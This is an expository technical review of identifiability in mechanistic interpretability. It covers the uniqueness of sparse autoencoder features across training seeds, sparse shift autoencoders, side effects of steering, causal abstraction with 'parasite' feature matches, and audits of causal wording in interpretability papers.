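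Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and close predictions don't guarantee that two models' representations are linearly related. Suppose two models answer only "yes" or "no". For the same three texts, the first model's log-odds of "yes" are 10, 20 and 30, and the second's are 10, 30 and 20. Their probabilities of "yes" differ by at most about two billionths, but no linear map relates the two sets of log-odds, since it would have to multiply all three by the same factor. A proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses a limit of this kind, in which both models' probabilities for the same token approach 1 and the difference between their predictions vanishes.

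### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

A linear map leaves researchers without preferred directions, so they need another criterion for choosing them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use sparsity. The idea is that a model has many more features than dimensions, but only a few are active on any one token. Let a be an activation vector and D a matrix whose columns are the learned directions, together called a dictionary. An encoder network computes a code c(a), which gives the strength of each feature, and training minimises

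‖a − D c(a)‖² + λ Σj |cj(a)|

on average over many tokens. The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps only the k largest entries of the code.

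According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless one makes further assumptions. To see why, suppose that every French text in a collection is also a legal text. "French" and "legal" have perpendicular directions, and the strength of each varies between 1 and 2. The table compares three pairs of directions in the plane of these two features, all arranged symmetrically around its diagonal:

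| Angle between the two directions | Reconstruction error | Active features | Penalty when both strengths are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 90° (true features) | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 37° | 0 | 2 | 1.49 |

The objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 does not distinguish between them. The activity penalty selects a single solution, the last pair, but this solution is wrong because its directions are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, 2), so both features mix "French" with "legal".

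Nested features cause a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of the word "lion", which should activate both a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for "lion". If the two features have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2. A dictionary that merges them into one direction for "lion" activates only one feature, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The general feature then fires on other words that start with L but not on "lion".

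The choice of sparsity rule also matters in practice. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reports how well features from four kinds of SAE correlate with named concepts in the language model Pythia-1.4B. For the relation between countries and their capitals, the correlation was 0.24 with a TopK SAE and 0.49 with the paper's own design. For adjectives and the adverbs formed with "-ly", the correlations ranged only from 0.83 to 0.92.

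### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Under stricter assumptions, sparsity does determine the dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, extend Xi and Bloem-Reddy's result about remaining ambiguities to models with noise, and use it to rederive a classic theorem. It makes three assumptions:

- Each activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most s directions.
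- Every combination of up to s features occurs, with strengths that vary freely.
- Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent. In technical terms, the spark of the dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, is greater than 2s.

The dictionary is then unique up to order and scale, even if it has more directions than the activations have dimensions.

The third assumption ensures that no activation vector has two different codes. If a vector had two codes, their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries and would make 2s directions linearly dependent. The second assumption isolates the individual directions. If s = 2, texts that are French and legal lie in one plane, and texts that are French and medical lie in another. The planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for "French". Any other dictionary of the same kind must span each plane with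 two of its own directions, so one of them must lie along that line. In the collection where every French text was a legal text, there was only one plane, so there was no intersection to identify the direction for "French".

Language models almost certainly violate the second assumption as stated. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, and many of them can't occur, since no token is both the word "lion" and a percentage sign. The argument about planes suggests that fewer combinations could be enough, but it also shows why nested features remain a problem. Every combination that includes "lion" also includes "starts with L", so these combinations share a plane instead of a line. The direction for "lion" is then determined only up to adding some multiple of the "starts with L" direction.

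Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training, but computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries. A lower bound is easier to compute. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. For any 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.036, so the bound can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active features per token. If a single pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, it can guarantee uniqueness for only one active feature. The true spark may be much larger than the bound, so an SAE that fails this check may still satisfy the condition. Passing the check shows only that no other dictionary of the permitted kind gives the same activations. It doesn't show that the activations are sparse sums, and the reconstruction errors of real SAEs suggest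 that they are so only approximately.

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the activations to depend nonlinearly on the latent variables. As in the earlier theorem on sparse nonlinear mixing, they assume a smooth, invertible mixing function and search for the model with the fewest connections between latent and observed variables. In their main theorem, they claim that comparing two groups of observed variables separates the latent variables that affect both groups from those that affect only one.

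One claim is that every latent variable is identifiable up to an elementwise map, given enough different groups. This would weaken the earlier theorem's condition, which a photograph of a centred object didn't meet. The new condition also allows variables to be isolated by subtraction. A pixel in the middle of the object responds only to brightness, and a pixel near its edge responds to both brightness and nearness, so subtracting the variable they share leaves nearness.

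That claim appears to be too strong. If we replace nearness with nearness plus brightness and adjust the mixing function, the middle pixel still depends only on brightness and the edge pixel still depends on both latent variables. The number of connections is the same, and the theorem doesn't assume that the latent variables are independent, so nothing rules out the replacement, and only brightness is recovered. The researchers' simulations did give a high MCC on data that met the condition, but they used a VAE, whose usual prior treats latent variables as independent. That prior may have supplied the missing assumption.

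The theorem wouldn't cover SAEs with more features than dimensions, because no smooth invertible function can map 32,768 freely varying latent variables to 768 activations. Penalising connections instead of activity may still be useful. On the image collection Shapes3D, it raised one disentanglement score of a VAE from 0.48 to 0.58, while penalising activity left the score at 0.48. But it didn't help a diffusion model on another collection, MPI3D, where the score was 0.68 without a penalty and 0.67 with the penalty on connections.

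### Different seeds, different features

To test how reproducible SAE features are, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They then matched features one to one across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

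Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were. The threshold is fairly generous, since a direction halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with both and could count as a match for either. But most similarities were clearly high or clearly low, and allowing several features to match the same counterpart hardly changed the result.

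One explanation is that the model has a long, fixed list of features and each SAE learns a different part of it. If so, every feature should eventually have a counterpart as more SAEs are trained. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share significantly better than one that reaches zero, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation. Larger SAEs also had less overlap with each other, whereas longer training increased the overlap.

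The number of shared features also depended on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs with an activity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. This fits the example of French legal texts, where the penalty favoured one pair of directions and TopK favoured none. But that example also shows that SAEs can share the wrong features. SAEs can also share features because they started from the same initial weights. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that these SAEs had all started from the same seed.

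Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function's many local optima, where training can stop. The uniqueness theorems concern only the best solution, so these results don't refute them, but researchers interpret the features that training finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that the functional behaviour of an SAE doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

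### Features that are easy to explain

Researchers often judge SAE features by whether a language model can write a good explanation of them, but a good explanation doesn't guarantee that another training run will find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose scored explanations by how well they predicted which of 200 text sequences activated a feature. The average score was 0.72, and features that more SAEs shared tended to score higher. But some features without a counterpart also had good explanations. One, which scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

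A high automated explanation score doesn't show that a language model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that these scores fail to separate trained language models from networks of the same type with random weights. A random network still gives the word "lion" a different activation vector from the word "tiger", so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "lion", and "the word lion" explains that feature very well. The network only preserves structure that was already in the text. Researchers who report explanation scores should therefore also report the scores for a random network.

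### Learning from pairs of texts

Additional data can make features identifiable where sparsity alone does not. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each express five concepts but differ in only three. The method assumes that the embedding is a linear function of the concepts, so the unchanged concepts cancel and the difference δ between two embeddings depends only on the concepts that changed.

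A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) has an encoder r that turns δ into a code and a decoder q that reconstructs δ from it. Both are linear apart from a constant shift. Training minimises

E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖r(δ)‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of the code. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of absolute values instead, since the count has no useful derivative.

The concept changes are provably identifiable up to order and scale if β equals the true average number of changed concepts and several other conditions hold. The changes must vary continuously, and the directions of the varying concepts must be linearly independent, so there can't be more varying concepts than embedding dimensions. Most importantly, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the others.

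Perfect reconstruction alone would determine the code only up to an unknown linear map. The limit on non-zero entries removes this ambiguity. Suppose language changes in half of the pairs and gender in the other half. The true code has one non-zero entry per pair, but a code that mixes the two concepts has more than one on average, so it exceeds the limit. If there are at least three concepts, none of them needs to change alone. For example, with language, gender and tense, it is enough that every pair changes two of them and that all three combinations occur.

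If language and gender always change together, the argument fails. The true code then has two non-zero entries for every pair, but almost every code that mixes the two concepts also has two. No number of pairs can therefore determine which directions are correct. If the two concepts also always change in the same proportion, all differences lie on one line, and the SSAE can learn only a single combined direction.

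The experiments used the final layer of two language models. The table gives the MCC for Gemma-2-2B, where the second column shows the best of four ordinary SAEs and the last shows a linear classifier trained on concept labels:

| Data | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts that may change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
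| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The first three data sets were partly artificial, so the researchers could control which concepts changed. The SSAE had by far its largest advantage when the concepts were correlated, which is where the theory predicts it should help. The advantage was smaller on the four real-world data sets, and for refusal and biographies it was well within the variation between runs. The classifier trained on labels did better than the SSAE on all four.

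These scores also don't test the theorem exactly. The theorem assumes that the code has one entry per varying concept, but in the language experiments it had as many entries as the embedding. When there is only one concept, the MCC is the highest correlation of any entry with that concept, which favours large codes. In a separate test, enlarging the code beyond the number of concepts reduced the MCC substantially but improved steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations).

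Joshi and colleagues suggest that users without suitable pairs can sample any two texts from a data set. But two random texts may differ in almost any way, so nearly every concept would vary somewhere in the collection of pairs. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the method has the same difficulty as an ordinary SAE. Its guarantee depends on pairs that hold most concepts fixed, which someone has to find or write.

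Even well-chosen pairs may not isolate the concepts people have in mind if one concept influences another. Suppose that making a text more formal also makes its sentences longer, that this effect is linear, and that some pairs differ in length alone. A code that uses formality and length needs two entries whenever formality changes, but one that uses formality and the part of length that formality doesn't explain needs only one. The second code satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the SSAE recovers that unexplained part, a noise term, instead of sentence length, just as nonlinear ICA did for brightness with the flash. The direction it learns for formality also makes sentences longer.

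## Whether changing a feature shows that it is a causal factor

Sentiment can be a cause in two systems. In the world, a diner's opinion of a meal causes the words of the review. Inside a network that processes the review, a sentiment feature may cause the answer "positive". Researchers who change the network's activations learn only about causes inside the network.

A feature can represent a cause of the data without affecting the network's output, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose every review in a collection begins with a star rating, and a network classifies the reviews by their stars. The diner's opinion caused both the stars and the adjectives. Someone could decode sentiment from the network's response to the adjectives, but that response doesn't affect the classification. Another network might guess sentiment from the length of a review. Length then affects the output, although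 adding sentences to a review doesn't change what the diner thought of the meal.

### Three claims about sentiment

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. For sentiment, the levels look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
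| Sentiment can be decoded from a layer | A classifier predicts sentiment from the activations for new texts | Whether later layers use this information |
| Changing the feature alters the output | A comparison of outputs with and without the change | Whether the change affects other concepts, and whether it works on other kinds of text |
| For this review, a different sentiment value would have changed the answer | A rerun on the same review in which only sentiment differs | Whether the same is true of any other review |

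Evidence for one level does not establish a claim at the next. Being able to decode a concept doesn't guarantee control over it, because the weights that read the concept can differ from the direction that changes it, as they did for nearness in the last section. Suppose a layer's activations are (s + t, t), where s is sentiment and t is formality. A linear classifier, or probe, with weights (1, −1) reads sentiment perfectly, but adding (1, −1) to the activations would also lower formality. The direction that raises sentiment alone is (1, 0). If no later layer uses these activations, adding either direction leaves the output unchanged, even though the probe still reads sentiment perfectly.

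The second level concerns averages. Suppose that steering raises the share of reviews that the network labels positive from 50 to 60 per cent. It may have changed the label of 10 per cent of all reviews from negative to positive, or it may have changed 30 per cent to positive and another 20 per cent to negative. The average effect doesn't show how steering affected the label of a particular review.

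Researchers can run a network on the same review again with different activations and observe the effect of the change directly, whereas in medicine nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the drug. But researchers may not know whether the new activations represent the same review with only the sentiment changed. If the change was (1, −1), the answer may have changed because of formality. Joshi and colleagues therefore require a counterfactual claim to specify which variables stay fixed. To keep formality fixed, researchers must first know how the activations represent it, which is again a question of identifiability.

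Successful steering also doesn't show that the network needs the feature. A network may infer sentiment from both the stars and the adjectives, with either enough for the right answer, so removing one has no effect. Researchers would need still more evidence to show that only one feature can produce the answer, because they would have to rule out every alternative.

### Features that track one concept but affect several

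*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether features that track one concept also affect only that concept. The team used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more often in training. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with probes trained on the labels.

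Probes had higher MCCs than the SAEs unless the correlation between the two values exceeded 0.9. SSAEs, which learn from differences between texts, did best or nearly best among the unsupervised methods. The paper reports that their MCC stayed steady even when the correlation was complete, "as its theory predicts". But the theory requires some pairs of texts in which one concept changes without the other. The MCC averages over all the concepts, so it may have stayed steady even if the SSAE failed to separate these two values.

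The team then measured how the SAEs divided the concepts among their features. Let Rij be the importance of feature i for predicting concept j, scaled so that each feature's importances sum to 1. The disentanglement of feature i is

Di = 1 + Σj Rij log Rij.

With a suitable base for the logarithm, the disentanglement score is 1 if the feature predicts a single concept and 0 if it predicts all of them equally well. A similar score, completeness, is high if a single feature predicts the concept. Disentanglement was high and completeness was low, so most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance. The team therefore expected that steering a single feature might affect its own concept too little, but did not expect it to affect other concepts.

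To steer a concept, they took the feature that correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in training. A probe on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They computed two scores:

- **Selectivity** is the size of a feature's effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of the other concepts.
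- **Independence** is the size of the effect on a concept value of its own feature, divided by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' features on it.

The table gives the means when the correlation in the training data was 0.1, with the best score in brackets:

| SAE | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (activity penalty) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
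| TopK | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

The four concepts have 11 values, so a feature for positive sentiment should leave the eight values of the other three concepts unchanged. If it changed each of them as much as it changed positive sentiment, its selectivity would be 1/8, or about 0.13. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is 43 per cent as large as the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, it is 15 per cent as large. The features affect their own concepts more than others, but most have substantial side effects. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 made no consistent difference. The TopK SAE's mean independence fell to 0.49 on Pythia but rose to 0.76 on Gemma.

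Interactions between features do not explain the side effects. When the team steered two features at once, their combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every condition. Suppose the sentiment feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and of "science" by 1, while the science feature raises them by 0.5 and 3. Steering both raises them by 2.5 and 4. The effects are perfectly additive, yet neither feature is selective. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that they control separate concepts.

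The paper cites an earlier finding that most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. The models may also have learned real associations between the concepts. They were trained on ordinary text, in which scientific articles and fantasy stories probably differ in sentiment and tense. Changing the sentiment might then change the network's predictions about the domain, even if the SAE has found the right feature. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also used simple sentences and very strong steering, which may have produced activations that never occur normally.

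In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) try to reduce side effects by making the directions in an SAE nearly perpendicular. During training, they penalise the sum of squared dot products between different directions. They then insert the SAE into the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tune the model around it. Accuracy on mathematical word problems did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. In one example, they swapped the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

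They report that stronger penalties made interventions more isolated, so the method may help build networks that are easier to control. But the fine-tuned model is a new network, so the result provides little evidence about the features of the original. They also prove that the average squared cosine between directions limits how far the effect of an intervention can differ from the ideal effect. In their ideal case, the model reads each feature without interference from the others, but a single feature may still affect several concepts in the output, so perpendicular directions do not guarantee that an intervention is selective.

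### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Causal abstraction sets a stricter test, in which changing a feature must have the effect that a simpler causal model predicts. For example, researchers might propose that a network adds two-digit numbers the way schools teach, by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and including the carry when adding the tens digits.

The test uses two problems, called the base and the source. For example, the base could be 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If we replace the base's carry with the source's, the school method gives 81. Researchers make the corresponding change in the network by running it on both problems and replacing the part of the base's activations that supposedly represents the carry with the same part of the source's. The network passes if it then answers 81. *Bucketing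 the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual score for this procedure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of problem pairs for which the network and the simpler model give the same answer after the change.

A network is unlikely to represent the carry in a single neuron. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), therefore learns a rotation of the activations, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. More generally, researchers translate the activations into new coordinates with an invertible function φ of their choice, called an alignment map, then swap a coordinate and apply the inverse of φ.

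What a successful match shows depends on which functions are allowed as φ. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Sutter and others which found that any network can be matched to any algorithm if φ can be any invertible nonlinear function. This is easiest to see when every problem has its own activation vector, because φ can then translate each vector into the value of the carry and which problem it is. Swapping the carry produces a combination such as "no carry, 27 + 64", which never occurs naturally. No real problem constrains how φ translates this combination back, so φ can be chosen to turn it into activations that make the network answer 81.

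The network then passes for every pair of problems, but only because φ contains the right answers. An unrestricted match shows little more than that the network can tell the problems apart and solve them. Nonlinear ICA had the same difficulty with unrestricted mixing functions.

### Several explanations of one network

A network can match more than one algorithm even under tighter restrictions. Sun and Toneva (2026) report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that explanations of this kind are not identifiable. One algorithm can fit several circuits, which are sets of network components that perform a task, and one circuit can fit several algorithms. The problem arises whether researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, or isolate a circuit and then interpret it.

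Two different algorithms can have identical outputs. For example, "(A and B) or C" is true in exactly the same cases as "(A or C) and (B or C)", so only experiments on a network's intermediate steps, not its outputs, could show which formula it follows.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate such a formula with 99.7 per cent accuracy. They then looked for a feature that represents the final answer and found a candidate in an early position, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. To interpret this score, they divided the inputs into groups within which the swaps worked. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was C. A feature that represents only C passes every test in this group. If A, B and C are each true half the time, such a feature would score 0.81 over all pairs, so the observed score is close to what one would expect if the feature represented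 C rather than the final answer. By repeating the procedure, the researchers recovered the intermediate step "A and B" and then A.

Sun and Toneva ask instead whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to say what it is. They tested their method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. The method compares two networks by changing parts of one that don't affect the task, then checking whether its representations are still more similar to the original's than to the other network's. If they aren't, the score is near 1. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

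The method can therefore detect some differences between algorithms that produce the same answers, but it requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. For one of their tests on language models, the researchers took this information from earlier studies of circuits. If several circuits fit the same model, the choice of circuit could affect the result.

### False matches with linear maps

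Sutter and colleagues show that even linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. Suppose that a network has two activations, c and s. The first is 1 for problems with a carry and −1 for the others, but no later layer uses it. The second is normally 0. If it falls below −0.5, the network's answer drops by 10, and if it rises above 0.5, the answer increases by 10. Now choose the linear map

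u1 = c,  u2 = s − c/2.

The problem 27 + 64 has u = (1, −0.5), and 18 + 11 has u = (−1, 0.5). Copying u1 from the second problem to the first gives (−1, −0.5), which translates back to c = −1 and s = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The network's answer therefore drops from 91 to 81, as the school method predicts. The reverse swap raises 29 to 39, also as predicted. A swap between two problems with the same carry leaves s at 0. The coordinate u1 therefore passes every test, even though the network never uses c to add.

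A parasite feature, as Sutter and colleagues call it, combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the network has both kinds of direction and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. Their theorem also seems to require that the network already gives the algorithm's answer without intervention. If the base and the source are the same problem, the swap changes nothing, so no map can correct a wrong answer.

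The addition task meets this condition. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99 per cent of the problems, but the researchers could not match its activations to the carry using rotations alone. They succeeded when they also allowed a linear transformation of two rotated coordinates. Several results suggest that they had found a parasite feature. One direction separated the problems with and without a carry, while changes along a perpendicular direction altered the answers. Removing both directions reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

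The best evidence comes from a variation of the experiment, in which the same method could use the carry to raise or lower the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. Carrying a 1 does not change a sum by 7, for example, so the method's success with 10 is weak evidence that the network uses the carry.

They found a similar false match for sentiment. Llama classified sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map that linked entertainment to positive sentiment and food to negative sentiment. When they swapped the topic, the intended label became on average 37 times more probable relative to the other, even with words that had not appeared in training. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that Llama infers sentiment from the topic. In Pythia-1B, a similar map let the gender of a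 singular subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Changing the features did affect the output in all of these experiments, but that doesn't show how the network normally works. It helps to check where unmodified inputs lie. When the researchers tested ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. A single direction could both separate the sentences and change the verb, whereas with the parasite features, the inputs differed along one direction and the outputs changed along another.

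The boundary between real and parasite features isn't entirely clear, because Sutter and colleagues define causal independence between directions only informally. Researchers have disagreed about similar cases. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others argued that an intervention is misleading if it relies on parts of the activations that normally have no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that relying on those parts doesn't by itself make an intervention unfaithful to the network.

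### Two audits of causal claims

Joshi and colleagues also examined whether the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the causal level of each claim's method and of its wording separately. Probing, for example, provides evidence at the first level and steering at the second. "Correlates with" belongs to the first level, "mediates" to the second, and "encodes" to the third. If a paper uses a probe to conclude that a model "encodes sentiment", its wording is therefore two levels above its evidence.

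Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 per cent had stronger wording than their method supports (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 63 per cent). The gap was one level for 41.1 per cent of claims and two levels for 12.4 per cent. Such wording was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial annotations, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method, 0.56 for the level of the wording and for the gap, and only 0.11 for the annotators' confidence. In the initial annotations, Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but the models agreed so little on confidence that this pattern may be specific to that model. The estimate of how common gaps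 are is more reliable, though models trained on the same literature may make the same mistakes.

The estimate also depends on how one interprets the wording. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a concept can be decoded, and the audit treated "may encode" as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording lowered the share to 47.0 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured the risk of misunderstanding, not whether the findings were correct.

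*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) calls for a reporting standard similar to the one in econometrics. Under this standard, researchers should state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy identifies the cause. In the main text, they should list the assumptions in a separate section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

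The main criticism is that papers treat evidence that a method worked as if it justified a causal interpretation. For example, copying activations may change the output through a route that the network normally doesn't use. Similarly, if removing a neuron has no effect, the network may still represent the concept across many neurons.

Lin and Liu's own audit is weaker than Joshi and colleagues'. One person coded ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a separate section on assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a measure of success as causal support without stating the necessary assumptions, and three did so in part. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no separate sections. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show what sections a paper contains, so the second count adds almost nothing. The two coders also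 had low agreement about whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coders may have had too little to read.

The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Researchers who claimed to have found the carry would have to state that their map doesn't connect unrelated directions, and say what result would count against that claim. The success with changes from 1 to 9 is one such result. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section could become a formality, so reviewers would have to check that authors list real assumptions and ways to refute them.

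### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers think interpretability does not need such assumptions. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose tasks on which success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results. If adding a direction reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, the direction is useful whether or not it is unique. This approach also avoids relying on measures such as reconstruction error or explanation scores, which can look good even when a method has found nothing of interest.

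Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. A system that detects sentiment from star ratings may classify every test review correctly but fail on reviews without stars. An identifiability analysis could have shown the developer that star ratings and wording always indicated the same sentiment in the training reviews. Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures, such as edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes on SAE features that fail on new kinds of data.

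This is a good answer to anyone who relies on a single test, but it doesn't show that identifiability guarantees success elsewhere. A theorem applies only to data that meet its assumptions, and even a correctly identified sentiment feature may fail on kinds of text absent from the training data. The pragmatist can also add reviews without stars to the test. For many applications, a varied set of tests is probably better evidence than a theorem whose assumptions nobody can check.

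The disagreement matters most in situations that researchers can't test in advance, which are common in safety work. Researchers then need a reason to expect that success on the available tasks will continue. Knowing how the network produces its answers could provide one, but only if the evidence rules out alternatives such as parasite features.

### What classification, steering and editing need

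Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses require different equivalence classes. For binary classification, identifiability up to a linear map and a shift is enough. In the example with activations (s + t, t), neither coordinate is sentiment alone, but a weighted sum of the two recovers it exactly. A flat boundary between positive and negative reviews also stays flat under any invertible linear map.

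One suggestion for steering is to rely on blockwise identifiability. If one block contains several aspects of sentiment and another contains the topic, a change within the first block does not change the topic. This is enough to make a text more positive in some way. But if enthusiasm and politeness belong to the same block, it is not enough to make the text more enthusiastic without also making it more polite.

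Blockwise identifiability doesn't guarantee that one steering direction will work for every text. The map within a block may be curved, so the same direction could increase enthusiasm in one text and politeness in another. But a linear guarantee can be enough if the researcher has suitable examples. If two texts differ only in sentiment, their activations differ by a multiple of (1, 0), which is the correct steering direction. Blockwise identifiability is therefore neither always sufficient nor always necessary, and Joshi and colleagues list the weakest sufficient class as an open question.

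Editing individual facts is more demanding, and the suggested requirement is elementwise identifiability. Correcting how a model represents a country's capital must leave its representations of the country's language and population unchanged. If a coordinate mixes two of these facts, changing it will alter both.

Even elementwise identifiability doesn't determine what later layers do with a feature. A network might represent sentiment in its own coordinate and still use that coordinate to predict the topic. Steering the coordinate would then change both. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steering many of the features likewise affected more than one concept. Researchers who steer or edit features therefore also have to measure the effects on other concepts.
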